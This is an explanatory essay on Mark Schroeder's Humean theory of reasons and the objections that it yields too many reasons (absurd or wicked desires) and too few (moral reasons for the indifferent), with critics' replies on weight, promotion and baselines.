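# The Too-Many-Reasons and Too-Few-Reasons Objections to Humean Theories of Reasons

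## What are the two objections, and what theory are they aimed at?

The Humean theory of reasons holds that whenever there is a reason for a person to do something, one of her desires, or a similar psychological state, explains why there is. It is named after David Hume, whose moral philosophy gives the passions a central place, though scholars dispute whether he held the view. Critics have long objected that the theory seems to leave out moral reasons for people who do not care about morality, and to include reasons to pursue absurd or wicked aims. Mark Schroeder, a philosopher then at the University of Southern California, answered both objections together in an article, *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007), and in a book, *Slaves of the Passions* (2007).

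The dispute is about normative reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of someone's doing something, whether or not she knows it. Motivating reasons, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), instead explain why she did what she did.

### Ronnie, Bradley and the definition of a reason

Schroeder builds the theory from an example. Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party tonight where there will be dancing, which Ronnie loves and Bradley cannot stand. The fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley, who has a reason to stay away because of it. Since the example mentions no other difference between them, the difference in their reasons must come from what they like or want.

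Few people would dispute that much. According to the Humean theory, every other reason works like Ronnie's too, which is why Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, calls it a parity thesis. Ronnie's reason to go to the party and his reason not to murder are both reasons, and Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, thinks it would be very surprising if the word simply had two unrelated meanings, so it makes sense to look for one account of both. Evers (2009), in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?*, also mentions a metaphysical attraction, which is that nobody has to postulate obscure normative entities if reasons depend on desires. But Ronnie's case does not prove the theory. An opponent can say that everyone has a standing reason, itself independent of any desire, to do what she desires, and that Ronnie's love of dancing only determines what he must do to comply with it.

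Everything therefore turns on how the desire does its explaining. Schroeder calls his own version of the theory Hypotheticalism, and its core is a definition, which Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, quotes from the book. What it is for a fact R to be a reason for an agent X to do an action A is for some p to meet two conditions:

- X has a desire, and p is its object;
- the truth of R is part of the explanation of why X's doing A promotes p.

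An action promotes p when it makes p more likely than it would be under some baseline. Schroeder's baseline is the agent doing nothing.

In Ronnie's case, X is Ronnie, A is going to the party, R is that there will be dancing there, and p is that Ronnie dances. He desires p. Going to the party makes it more likely that he will dance than doing nothing would, so A promotes p. R is part of why going has this effect, so R is a reason for Ronnie to go. R is just as true in Bradley's case, and going might well raise the chance that he dances. But Bradley has no desire to dance, or any other desire that going would promote because of the dancing.

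Ronnie's desire appears in the definition but not in R. It is a background condition, which must hold for a fact to be a reason but is not part of the reason. Many philosophers, both Humeans and their opponents, have thought that the desire is part of the reason, so that Ronnie's reason, strictly speaking, is that there will be dancing *and he likes to dance*. Schroeder replies that we do not treat other things this way. For example, someone has to satisfy certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions are not parts of the president.

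Whether desires are part of reasons or only background conditions for them affects whether people can share reasons. If Ronnie's liking for dancing were part of his reason, his reason would be partly a fact about Ronnie, and nobody else could share it. A Humean who made desires part of reasons could therefore never allow the same fact to be a reason for everyone. If desires are background conditions, she can try to allow this, and Schroeder does so by hypothesizing that nearly any desire would be enough to explain a moral reason.

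He also argues from deliberation. Someone who deliberates well thinks about her reasons, and she can deliberate well about a party without thinking about her own desires. David Sobel, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that this proves much. A man who tells himself each morning that he likes coffee, before setting off to get some, is plodding, but he is not deliberating badly. We may leave our desires unmentioned because they are obvious, much as we cite the spark and not the oxygen when we explain a fire. That seems right, and it weakens the argument from deliberation. It does not affect the comparison with presidents and carrots, and Sobel allows that one can drop the argument from deliberation without making the desire part of the reason again.

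Bedke finds an odder problem with Ronnie's reason to dance when he is on the dance floor. The definition requires a fact that explains why his dancing makes it more likely that he dances, and the best candidate Bedke can find is that by dancing he makes it the case that he dances. Nobody would give that as a reason, and "I enjoy it" is far better. But this complaint is about which fact is the reason. If the odd fact counts, Ronnie does have a reason to dance, as he should. The objections about too many and too few reasons concern who has a reason to do what, and Bedke remarks that Hypotheticalism gives no novel answer to that question.

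### Too few reasons

Liz does not care about morality, other people's approval or their pain. If torturing children is really wrong, then surely there is a reason for her not to do it, even though she is indifferent. Similarly, Katie's need for help seems to be a reason for anyone to help her. Schroeder calls such reasons agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for everyone in the relevant group, which in the case of moral reasons is every agent. The Humean theory says that each of these people must have a desire that explains her reason as Ronnie's desire explains his, but nothing seems to guarantee that Liz has one.

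Some moral reasons are less widely shared. Larry walked out on his wife and infant daughter, Anne, two years ago and has no interest in how they are doing. The fact that Anne is his daughter is a reason for him to support her, but not a reason for a stranger to do so. Schroeder treats this case as an instance of the general one, since Larry's reason plausibly derives from a reason everyone has to see that any children they bring into the world have a good life.

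The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the difficulty as a clash between three claims:

- there is a reason for someone to do something only if doing it would serve a desire of hers;
- an act is morally wrong for someone only if there is a reason for her not to do it;
- some acts are morally wrong for anyone, whatever she desires.

Philosophers who kept the Humean claim had to give up something else, and three of them gave up different things.

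J. L. Mackie held that moral requirements, if there were any, would give reasons to everyone. He thought no reasons are like that, and concluded that moral claims are uniformly false, a view called an error theory of morality. He denied that any "categorically imperative element is objectively valid", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*. A categorical imperative applies to a person regardless of what she wants. Schroeder calls this only one reading of Mackie's argument.

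As Schroeder reports his view, Gilbert Harman kept moral claims true by holding that they bind only people who have implicitly entered into certain agreements with others. That makes him a relativist in the sense defined in his *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978). Relativism in this sense requires that one person be under a moral demand and another not, with no more basic moral demand on both of them that accounts for the difference. If Jack must pay George ten dollars and Mary need not, that isn't enough for relativism, because Jack may have borrowed the money, and both may be under the same demand to pay their debts.

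Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that an act can be wrong for someone who has no reason to avoid it. She compared morality with etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to a man who thinks it nonsense, yet he may have no reason to follow it. Similarly, torture would still be wrong for Liz, but an amoral man "may deny that he has any reason to trouble his head" over a moral demand (quoted in Hauptli, *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, 2013). Foot did not think this view would undermine morality. She pointed out that the people of Leningrad held out through the siege without being troubled by the thought that only their fellow citizens' contingent loyalty stood between them and the Germans. She later changed her mind about whether moral judgments necessarily supply reasons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,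 *Philippa Foot*, 2018).

A critic of the Humean theory can accept nearly all of this reasoning and use it to reject the theory. If the theory is true, there are no reasons that everyone has regardless of their desires. But Liz has such a reason, so the theory is false. This is the too-few-reasons objection, and it is as valid as the sceptical arguments. The choice between them depends on whether one is more confident of the theory or of Liz's reason, and most people will be more confident of Liz's reason.

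A Humean who doubts morality's authority may dismiss moral examples, but she will find it harder to dismiss one about prudence, in a line of argument that goes back to Thomas Nagel. Suppose I am going to Israel in six months and will regret not having learned Hebrew if I know none by then. I seem to have a reason to start studying now, even if I do not now care about the regret or the Hebrew.

### Too many reasons

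The other objection starts from the fact that people want all sorts of things. Schroeder's Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, so she must stake out victims, whet her axe and practise her swing. His Aunt Margaret wants to recreate, on Mars, a scene from page 78 of the November 2001 Martha Stewart Living catalogue. Nobody will lend her a spacecraft, so she must build one in her backyard. It is natural to say that there is no reason at all for Lucille to stake out victims or for Margaret to start building. But the definition implies that there is a reason in each case. In Margaret's, the fact that no one else will provide a spacecraft helps to explain why building her own promotes what she wants.

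Philosophers have many older examples of the same kind, about people who want to eat a saucer of mud or count blades of grass. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, these examples do not refute a theory on which a desire is only *necessary* for a reason. Bernard Williams held only this weaker view. Schroeder's definition is vulnerable to them because it says what being a reason consists in. It therefore makes a desire, an action that promotes it, and a fact that explains the connection *sufficient* for a reason as well.

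Schroeder grants the critic that a Humean who tries to exclude silly and wicked desires faces a dilemma. If the Humean says that a real desire aims at something there is reason to want, they have used the notion of a reason to explain what a desire is, and cannot then use desires to explain reasons. If they describe desires in purely psychological terms, Lucille's and Margaret's will count as desires.

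Answering one objection also makes the other harder to answer. If an action promotes a desire only when it is *necessary* for getting what the agent wants, then a man who wants little besides a new pair of shoes has no reason to help Katie, since he can buy shoes without helping anyone. If any rise in his chance of getting shoes is enough, he may have a reason to help her. But then Lucille has a reason to do anything that makes a successful murder slightly more likely, whether or not she needs to do it. Conversely, every restriction that takes a reason away from Lucille makes it harder to find one for Liz. Schroeder loosens the theory, and he admits that this makes Hypotheticalism especially vulnerable to a critic who thinks that for any Humean "the bar is already too low".

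### Proportionalism

Reasons also have weight, which is how much they count when we compare them with other reasons. Humeans have usually accepted what Schroeder calls Proportionalism, the view that a reason's weight varies with the strength of the desire behind it and with how well the action promotes that desire. Rieder (2016), in *Why I'm still a proportionalist*, says that many take this to be the default Humean view. It fits Ronnie's case, since his reason to go to the party is stronger the more he wants to dance, and weaker if there are plenty of other places to dance tonight.

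The simplest way to make the view precise is to multiply:

weight = strength of desire × rise in probability

Proportionalism does not fix a formula, so for illustration this example multiplies the strength of a desire by the increase in the chance of satisfying it, using invented numbers. Margaret's desire for her Martian scene has a strength of 100. Her chance of getting it is zero if she does nothing and 0.3 if she starts building, so her reason to build weighs 100 × 0.3 = 30. Her desire for a quiet summer at home has a strength of 10, and staying out of the backyard raises her chance of that by 0.9, so her reason to stay out weighs 10 × 0.9 = 9. If these are all her reasons, she ought to build the spacecraft.

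The man who wants shoes wants them with a strength of 5. Helping Katie raises his chance of getting them by 0.001, perhaps because a grateful Katie might mention a sale. His reason to help her therefore weighs 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, and Margaret's reason is 6,000 times as weighty. Suppose he also wants to watch television with a strength of 5, and staying on the sofa raises his chance of doing so by 0.8. His reason to stay there weighs 4, which is 800 times the weight of his reason to help Katie. Other numbers would change the ratios, but someone defending Proportionalism cannot rule these numbers out, because a person can want something absurd very much, or have only desires that helping Katie barely serves.

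Both results are worse than the ones the objections began with. One might come to accept that Margaret has *some* reason to build a spacecraft, but it is much harder to believe that she *ought* to build it, all things considered. By the same reasoning, if Lucille wants to be an axe-murderer above all else, she ought to stake out her victims. Katie's case raises the opposite problem, because it is not enough for everyone to have some faint reason to help her or to refrain from murder. If murder is really wrong, the reason against it must be a good one, and equally good for everyone.

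Schroeder argues that both objections are persuasive mostly because of Proportionalism, a further thesis that a Humean can reject. A desire may explain why there is a reason without its strength determining how much the reason weighs. Margaret's reason could then be very slight however badly she wants her scene on Mars, and the shoe-buyer's reason to help Katie could be weighty although his desire for shoes is weak. Schroeder acknowledges that rejecting Proportionalism does not fully answer the objections. He still has to accept that Lucille has a reason to stake out victims, if only one too slight to be worth mentioning, and explain why an indifferent person's desires should support helping Katie at all. He also needs another account of weight, one that makes the reason to help Katie weighty and Lucille's slight.

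## Do absurd or wicked desires give reasons?

Schroeder thinks that Margaret's and Lucille's desires both give them reasons. But he thinks these reasons weigh almost nothing, and that people will sincerely deny that such slight reasons exist. If he is right, Margaret will seem to us to have no reason to start building whether or not she has one, so the intuition that she has none is poor evidence against the theory.

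### Why a slight reason sounds like no reason

Schroeder begins by noting that the sentence "there is a reason for Margaret to build a spacecraft" does not specify how weighty the reason is or what it is. He argues that listeners fill both gaps by assuming that the reason is a good one.

People mostly talk about reasons in order to decide what to do, so when someone mentions one, listeners assume it is weighty enough to consider. Many reasons are not that weighty. Schroeder suggests that if God listed all the pros and cons of an action, the list might be infinitely long, and only the top of it would deserve attention.

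The missing content matters because of what the philosopher of language Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity: make your contribution as informative as is required. Slight reasons are far more common than weighty ones, and there is a slight reason for a vast range of actions. A speaker who says there is "a reason" for one of them, and means only a slight one, tells her listeners almost nothing, so she should at least say what the reason is. If she doesn't, they infer that she has a weighty reason in mind, because that would make her statement worth making.

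Schroeder therefore predicts that when an action has only a very poor reason in its favour, the bare claim that there is a reason to do it will sound false. The claim should sound less false once the speaker names the reason, and even less false when she adds that the reason is poor.

Schroeder tests this on an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. The claim that you have a reason to eat your car sounds obviously false. It still sounds crazy, but slightly less so, when we add that the reason is that your car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, since if anything were a reason to eat a car, that would be. We then add that it is a terrible reason, so bad that you would be irrational even to raise the question of whether to eat your car. Schroeder thinks the original claim now sounds somewhat more reasonable. Margaret's case should go the same way once we hear that her reason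 is that nobody else will get her furniture to Mars, and that it is a very weak reason.

Most readers will probably hear the improvement, though the only evidence is how a few sentences sound to Schroeder and to them. But someone who thinks there is *no* reason to eat a car would also expect this improvement. A speaker who adds that her reason deserves no weight has taken back nearly everything her listener objected to, and a false claim usually sounds better when the speaker has partly withdrawn it.

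Suppose I say that you have a reason to eat your car, namely that it is blue, but that this is a very poor reason. Naming the reason and calling it poor don't make the claim any more plausible. So the iron in Schroeder's example must make some difference of its own, presumably because people need iron. This supports Schroeder, although an opponent can say that the value of health explains the difference without appealing to desires.

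Choices between otherwise equal options give better evidence. Schroeder's Joel, whom Sinclair discusses in *Promotionalism, Motivationalism and Reasons to Perform Physically Impossible Actions*, has many strong desires that he can satisfy by staying in Los Angeles and one desire, for a kind of ice cream, that he can satisfy only in Madison. Joel would probably say that there is no reason for him to move. But suppose he had to leave Los Angeles anyway and choose between Madison and an otherwise identical town without the ice cream. He would choose Madison for the ice cream, which suggests that it gave him some reason to move there all along. Similarly, if Margaret had to choose between two evening classes that she would enjoy equally, it seems sensible for her to pick the one that would bring her Martian scene a little nearer.

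No such test is available for Lucille. Anything that helps her become a successful axe-murderer also makes it more likely that someone will be murdered, which is a weighty reason against it, so her own slight reason is never the only one left to decide a choice. Our judgements about cases therefore give the Humean some support on absurd desires but none on wicked ones. For Lucille, Schroeder has only his definition, which implies that she has a reason, and an explanation of why we would deny it anyway. He describes his reply as accepting the unintuitive result and trying to explain away its unintuitiveness.

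The explanation also works only if the reasons are slight, so it cannot be combined with Proportionalism. Schroeder concedes in the book that his reply requires "enough of an account of the weight of reasons" to show that they are slight (quoted in Shackel 2013, *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons*). Sobel finds the argument compelling given its premises, but he points out that it assumes Proportionalism is false, so Schroeder cannot also use it to argue against Proportionalism.

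Justin Snedegar rejects the conversational explanation and offers a contrastivist one, on which a fact is only ever a reason to do one thing *rather than* another. In an example from a review of his book *Contrastive Reasons*, someone with a splitting headache has a reason to spend the evening reading rather than clubbing, but no reason to read rather than knit. It is a mistake to ask whether the headache is a reason to read without specifying an alternative. On this view, "there's no reason to cry over spilled milk" can be true when the alternative is mopping it up, even if crying is preferable to some other alternatives. Schroeder, by contrast, thinks the sentence is false but sounds true.

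I doubt that this helps much with Margaret. If her desire counts at all, the fact that nobody will give her a spacecraft favours building one over gardening, and over anything else that would leave the scene on page 78 unbuilt. To defend the denial relative to those alternatives, we would already have to assume that her desire doesn't count.

### Too many facts

Margaret and Lucille seem to have reasons for too many actions. In *Slaves of the Passions? On Schroeder's New Humeanism*, Alex Gregory (2011) objects that Schroeder also counts too many facts as reasons for a single action, even when the action is sensible.

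Suppose Gregory wants to get to work comfortably and it may rain. A friend with a car might offer him a lift, so making friends raises his chance of a comfortable journey. Schroeder's definition requires only that a reason be *part* of what explains this. The fact that friends can give lifts is part of the explanation, but so are the facts that the insides of cars tend to stay dry, that cars move, and that the government maintains a road between his house and his workplace. If negative facts can explain things, the fact that cars do not generally contain rhinoceroses is also part of the explanation. Under this definition, each of these facts is a reason for Gregory to make friends.

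Gregory anticipates and answers the conversational explanation. It covers reasons that we overlook because they weigh so little, but he thinks the dryness of cars is not relevant to making friends in the way it would need to be to have any weight. The car test seems to support him, since "You have a reason to make friends, which is that the government maintains the road to your office, but it's a poor reason" sounds more like the example of the blue car than the example of the iron.

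Still, Gregory may be too strict about which facts can be reasons. To someone who has just moved to a country where floods have washed out most roads, "they keep up the road to your office" could be worth mentioning in favour of befriending a colleague who drives. But it sounds wrong to count this as a *further* reason, on top of the lift the colleague could give.

Fogal offers an explanation for this in *Reasons, Reason, and Context*. Billy loves to dance, and there will be dancing at a party. You can say that the dancing is a reason for him to go, or that his love of dancing is, but saying that he therefore has two reasons would be double-counting, unless, say, someone also pays him for every dance party he attends. A speaker can normally cancel a misleading suggestion by adding a few words, but Fogal knows of no addition that fixes this one, so he does not think Grice's maxims explain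 it. He thinks the two facts support going only in combination, and that we mention one to stand for both, depending on what our listeners already know.

Schroeder can answer part of this objection. According to Shackel, he already accepts that if there is a reason to do something, the fact that there is one is also a reason to do it, but the two together weigh no more than the first alone. He could likewise say that dry cars and maintained roads are reasons that add no weight to the one about the lift.

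Fogal's explanation is more awkward for Schroeder elsewhere. If we call one of the two facts the reason only for convenience, a deep difference between Ronnie's reason and the desire in its background is doubtful. Schroeder needs that difference to explain how people with different desires can share a reason.

I think Gregory's objection succeeds against the definition as Schroeder wrote it. It does less damage to the Humean idea behind the definition, because Gregory does have a reason to make friends, and the dispute is only over how many facts count as reasons. But Schroeder cannot simply require a reason to be the whole explanation. As Gregory points out, each desire would then explain very few reasons, and Schroeder needs each to explain a great many to show that everyone has moral reasons.

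### Desires that rest on mistakes

Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. In Schroeder's version, which Atheist Ethicist's *Having Reasons* (2018) retells, Bernie asks for a gin and tonic and gets petrol on ice. Bernie thinks he has a reason to take a sip, and his belief explains why he lifts the glass. But it seems that nothing actually counts in favour of his drinking petrol.

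Bernie's desire for a gin and tonic is no problem for the Humean, because sipping petrol doesn't make him any more likely to drink one. But he has probably also formed a desire to drink what is in *this* glass. Taking a sip promotes that desire, partly because the glass is in his hand. So if desires that rest on false beliefs can give reasons, the fact that the glass is in his hand is a reason for him to sip.

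In the book, Schroeder accepts that absurd and wicked desires give reasons. Russ Shafer-Landau objects to this in *Three problems for Schroeder's hypotheticalism* (2012), and so does McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*. McPherson also argues that Schroeder cannot defend his view by appealing to his distrust of "no reason" intuitions. Those intuitions should weaken as we describe a case more fully, and we can describe this kind of case as fully as we like. But if we tell Bernie that he has a reason to drink the petrol, that the reason is the fact that the glass is in his hand, and that it is a very poor reason, the claim still sounds false.

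McPherson's other, more basic argument is that Schroeder cannot discredit all intuitions that someone lacks a reason without losing his starting point. Schroeder's theory starts from the judgement that the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go to the party but not for Bradley, and the part about Bradley is one of these intuitions. He could weaken the judgement and say that Bradley merely has a much worse reason than Ronnie. But then the example would show desires affecting how much a reason *weighs*, which is an awkward starting point for a Humean who rejects Proportionalism.

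In *Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy*, Schroeder (2010) confesses that he let uninformed desires give reasons partly to show that his reply to the too-many-reasons objection could defend even an unrestricted theory. He still thinks it can, but he says it would be easy to limit Hypotheticalism to informed desires, as long as the limit does not involve "an essentially normative clause".

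The condition guards against the same circularity that defeats a Humean who builds reasons into the definition of desire. Schroeder wants to explain reasons in non-normative terms and everything else normative in terms of reasons, so he cannot count only the desires that a person *ought* to have, or would have if she deliberated *well*. He could instead exclude desires that depend on false beliefs about non-normative matters. Whether Bernie's belief is false depends on what is in the glass, and whether his desire rests on that belief depends on his psychology. We can settle both questions without knowing what he has reason to do.

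A rule that excludes desires resting on mistakes works better than one that counts only the desires a person would have if she knew everything. With that knowledge, she would know how the novel on her bedside table ends and would no longer want to find out, yet she surely has a reason to read on. The first rule keeps her desire to find out, and it excludes Bernie's desire to drink what is in his glass, which he mistakes for a gin and tonic. He still wants a gin and tonic, but that desire gives him no reason to sip from this glass.

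Margaret's desire for a scene on Mars may also fail to give her a reason if she has it only because of false beliefs about Mars. If she knows what Mars is like and still wants the scene there, her desire does give her a reason.

No limit on which desires give reasons would rule out every odd reason. Sinclair's example is Caterina, an American citizen who wants to be president. There is nothing mistaken about this desire, and she would be more likely to fulfill it if she used advanced telepathy to plant an intention to vote for her in every voter's mind. By Schroeder's definition, she therefore has a reason to do so, although it is physically impossible. Schroeder also cannot dismiss all such reasons as slight. Sinclair, drawing on an argument of Bart Streumer's, points out that if we can have reasons to do the impossible, our strongest reason is plausibly to travel back in time and prevent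 the Crusades, slavery and both world wars.

The obvious remedy is to say that people have reasons to do only what they can do. Sinclair calls this ad hoc, since an impossible act would promote a desire in the same way as a possible one. But anyone who thinks that suffering gives us reasons to prevent it, Humean or not, has to explain why nobody has a reason to go back in time and stop the Crusades. Humeans should be able to use whatever explanation non-Humeans give.

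Lucille is a harder case. Suppose she wants to be an axe-murderer even though she knows, and has vividly imagined, what her victims will feel, how their families will grieve and what happens to murderers who get caught. Schroeder can't rule out her desire on the ground that she fails to appreciate the overwhelming reason not to have it. That there is such a reason is a normative truth, and a limit that required her to appreciate it would break his own condition. So Lucille still has a reason to stake out victims, and Schroeder has to say that it is very slight. He can't explain this by saying that she hardly cares, since she wants to be an axe-murderer above all else, or that staking out victims would hardly help, since she can't succeed without it.

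## Could any desire at all give a reason to act morally?

A Humean who agrees that even Liz has a reason not to torture children must find some desire of hers that explains this reason. Schroeder suggests that almost any desire would explain it, so it doesn't matter which ones Liz has.

### One reason, several desires

Schroeder starts with a case in which two desires explain the same reason. Susan wants a cup of coffee, and this desire explains why she has a reason to visit the lounge, namely that she can get coffee there. She also wants to talk shop about an idea she has had, and philosophers tend to gather where there is coffee, so this desire explains the same reason. She would still have the reason if she lost one of these desires but kept the other. In his terminology, her desires overdetermine the reason. He can say this because he treats desires as background conditions. If they were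 parts of reasons, Susan would have two reasons instead of one.

Either a desire for coffee or a desire for conversation would give Susan a reason to visit the lounge, but someone with neither desire has no such reason. Other reasons could be supported by many more desires. According to the overdetermination hypothesis, some reasons can be supported by any desire an agent could have, or nearly any. If moral reasons are like this, anyone who wants anything at all has them. A creature with no desires would not have them, but Schroeder doubts that such a creature would be an agent.

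David Velleman had proposed a simpler way for a Humean to find reasons that everyone shares. He suggested that there may be some desire or aim that one must have to be an agent at all. Schroeder objects that this requires strong assumptions about agency. He also thinks it makes moral reasons depend on desires in the wrong way. To explain how, he distinguishes two senses in which a moral reason might be independent of desire, which Evers quotes from the book. A reason has *weak* modal status if it does not depend on the contingent desires of anyone in particular. It has *strong* modal status if, whichever desire we pick, the agent would still have the reason without that desire.

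Suppose every agent necessarily wants to understand herself, and this desire explains her reason to help Katie. The reason then has weak status, because no agent could lack the desire, but it doesn't have strong status, because it depends on that one desire. An overdetermined reason has both, because if the agent lacked any one of the desires that support it, others would still support it.

### How little it takes to promote a desire

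This shows only that a Humean can consistently believe in reasons that everyone has. To make it plausible that nearly any desire supports acting morally, Schroeder needs it to be very easy for an action to promote a desire.

Some accounts make it hard. Christine Korsgaard, a critic of the Humean view, takes Humeans to derive a person's reasons from what she is already going to do. Schroeder replies that an account this narrow does not even fit Ronnie, who wants to dance but has a reason to go to a party. A more common account is that an action promotes a desire only if it is necessary for satisfying it. Schroeder tests this one on a choice between three routes home from work, for a driver who wants to be home by six:

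- Timely gets her home by six but goes through an ugly part of town.
- Compromise is pretty and gives her a fifty-fifty chance of being home by six.
- Scenic is equally pretty but is sure to get her home late.

Neither Timely nor Compromise is necessary, since she could take the other. So on the common account she has a reason to take one or the other, but no reason to take Timely and no reason to take Compromise, which is hard to believe. If she also wants a pleasant drive, it may make sense for her to take Compromise, but never Scenic. The two are equally pretty, so the reason to prefer Compromise must be its chance of getting her home by six. Schroeder then lowers that chance to a third, a quarter and finally one per cent. Compromise is still better than Scenic, so she still has some reason to take it.

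This is why Schroeder's definition of promotion requires only some rise in probability above the baseline of doing nothing. In the book he applies it to Mary, who wants a new pair of shoes. Being wrong about any proposition could lead her into further mistakes, until one of them gets in the way of buying shoes. Schroeder concludes that her desire for shoes gives her a reason, for any proposition, to believe it only if it is true. He thinks acting morally might likewise promote nearly any desire as much as Compromise promotes the driver's when her chance of being home by six is minuscule.

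The route example shows that a small rise in probability can be enough to give someone a reason. But in that example we already know that Compromise gives the driver a better chance than Scenic. We don't know that helping Katie gives everyone a better chance of getting whatever they want, so the hypothesis needs an argument for that claim.

### What is "doing nothing"?

Evers asks what "doing nothing" means. If it means sitting completely still, nobody can have a reason to sit still, because sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. If it means carrying on as before, then likewise nobody can have a reason to carry on. If it means doing anything other than the action in question, then giving Katie £99 counts as doing nothing when the action is giving her £100, and the extra pound may not make what the giver wants any more likely.

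The choice matters a great deal when the differences in probability are tiny. Suppose a man wants new shoes, and his chance of getting them is 0.301 if he helps Katie, who may mention a sale. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What he might do instead | Chance of shoes | Effect of helping Katie | Does his desire give him a reason to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit absolutely still | 0.300 | +0.001 | Yes |
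| Go on watching television, with its advertisements | 0.302 | −0.001 | No |
| Walk to the shoe shop | 0.900 | −0.599 | No |

The route example doesn't settle which row to use. Neither Scenic nor sitting still in the office car park gives the driver any chance of being home by six, so Compromise comes out ahead of both. Evers adds that if no baseline is objectively correct, there is no objective fact about whether the man has a reason to help. Even if we settle on sitting still, the verdict depends on the figures, because if the shop might telephone him at home, sitting still could give him a better chance than helping.

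Behrends and DiPaolo (2011), in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, go further and doubt that promoting a desire has to make its satisfaction more likely. In one of their cases, Julie can press a button that is certain to give her what she wants, but if she doesn't, someone called Black will make sure she gets it anyway. By Schroeder's definition, pressing the button does not promote her desire, which seems wrong. Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, agrees, and proposes that an action can promote a desire either by making its satisfaction more likely or by making the world fit it better. Someone who wants six bars of chocolate is closer with four than with three. A pill that adds a thousand years to your life promotes your desire to live forever, even if your chance of living forever stays at zero. DiPaolo and Behrends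 (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, reply that you probably also want the extra thousand years, and that this desire would explain your reason to take the pill. Whoever is right about the pill, Schroeder can't use fit to explain the reason to help Katie, because helping her does not make the world any more like one in which the man has new shoes.

Elson's *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* (2019) named the general difficulty the "sticky baseline": if promoting an outcome means beating a baseline, nobody can have a reason to stay at the baseline. Yet if someone offers you £1,000 to do nothing for ten minutes, you surely have a reason to do nothing. Elson also considers Eden Lin's proposal that an action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than it was before the agent acted. But the earlier probability already reflects what the agent is likely to do. On this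 proposal, a woman who was certain to help Katie would not make anything more likely by helping, and so would have no reason to help.

Elson's own solution sets the baseline as low as possible. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than *some* other action open to the agent would. The man's desire for shoes then gives him a reason to help Katie, since he would be less likely to get them by sitting still. But it also gives him a reason to do anything else open to him except the action least likely to get him shoes. Elson accepts that this makes "reasons cheap". This is much harder for Schroeder to accept, because he needs to explain moral reasons in particular.

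### Reasons to do everything

McPherson argues that Schroeder's theory already makes reasons too easy to have. The extreme result, which he calls explosion, is that every consideration gives every agent a reason for every act.

He starts with a counterpart to the Mary example. Suppose you are looking for your keys, which are in the kitchen, and you wrongly believe that Amy has them. If you also wrongly believe that Amy is in the kitchen, you will go there and find your keys. If you know that she is miles away, you won't. So a false belief can help you get what you want, and this could happen with any proposition. If the mere possibility that a mistake would harm her gives Mary a reason to believe a proposition only if it is true, then the mere possibility that a mistake would help her gives her a reason to believe it only if it is false.

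The same problem arises for actions. Schroeder wrote in the book that a driver who wants to be home on time has a reason to do anything that has "some chance" of getting her there. That would give her a reason to scratch her ear or try to drive off a cliff, since either has some chance of getting her home on time, if only through an extremely improbable quantum event.

Schroeder replies that he does not accept this account of promotion, though he admits that the book suggests it. His stricter official definition requires a *rise* in probability. Driving off a cliff presumably makes the driver less likely to get home than doing nothing would, so her desire to be home gives her no reason to do it.

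The problem remains under the stricter definition, because people have many desires. Suppose any act is as likely to raise the chance of satisfying a given desire as to lower it, and affects each desire independently. For someone with twenty desires, the probability that helping Katie promotes none of them is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Nearly everyone would then have a reason to help her, as Schroeder wants. But by the same calculation, nearly everyone would also have a reason to harm her, or to paint her fence green.

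The definition of a reason also requires a particular fact to help explain why the act promotes the desire, but McPherson conjectures that this requirement can't keep the unwanted reasons out. If Katie's need for help can explain why helping her promotes a desire for shoes, it can equally explain why harming her does. For example, someone in need of help may be easier to rob, and the stolen money would buy shoes.

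McPherson therefore asks for accounts of promotion and explanation that meet three conditions. They must yield some reasons for everyone without yielding all of them, make clear why these relations between facts and desires should matter, and produce reasons that come close to common-sense morality. He thinks the last condition is especially hard to meet, because promotion and explanation work the same way whatever the desire or action. He calls it "wishful thinking" to hope that making them easier to satisfy will produce reasons to help people and not to hurt them.

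Schroeder could try to answer as he did about Lucille, by accepting the extra reasons and calling them slight. But his account of weight relies on the reasons that everyone shares, and he agrees that an explosion of reasons would leave no reason weightier than any other. He describes the task as a tightrope walk and says he doesn't know whether it can succeed.

The hypothesis may also fail to give every agent a reason to help Katie. Even for an agent with twenty desires, there is a one in a million chance that helping her promotes none of them, and for an agent with only three, the chance is one in eight. If someone's only desire is that Katie go without help, helping her promotes none of their desires. Such people may not exist, but Schroeder set out to explain reasons that every *possible* agent has. Lin (2015), in *Prudence, Morality, and the Humean Theory of Reasons*, concludes that any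 Humean must concede that a person can sometimes have no reason to act morally or prudently.

Prudence is also a problem for Humeans. The traveller who will need Hebrew in six months may have no desire today that studying now would serve, even though it would serve desires he will have later. Lin argues that Humeans must make the concession even if a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants, although in that case a new variant of the theory might avoid it for prudence.

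### Would it be enough?

Suppose everyone did have a desire that helping Katie would promote. Evers thinks this might still not give us moral reasons as many philosophers understand them. He suggests that Kant and Mackie, among others, have in mind what he calls wholesale desire independence, meaning that whether someone has a moral reason does not depend on the content of *any* of her desires, taken singly or together. An overdetermined reason does not meet this condition, because Susan would keep her reason if she lost either one of her desires but not if she lost both.

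As an argument against the Humean theory, this would come close to assuming the theory is false, since no version of the theory could pass the test. Evers argues more narrowly that if our concept of a moral reason includes wholesale independence, Schroeder has not saved moral claims from Mackie's error theory.

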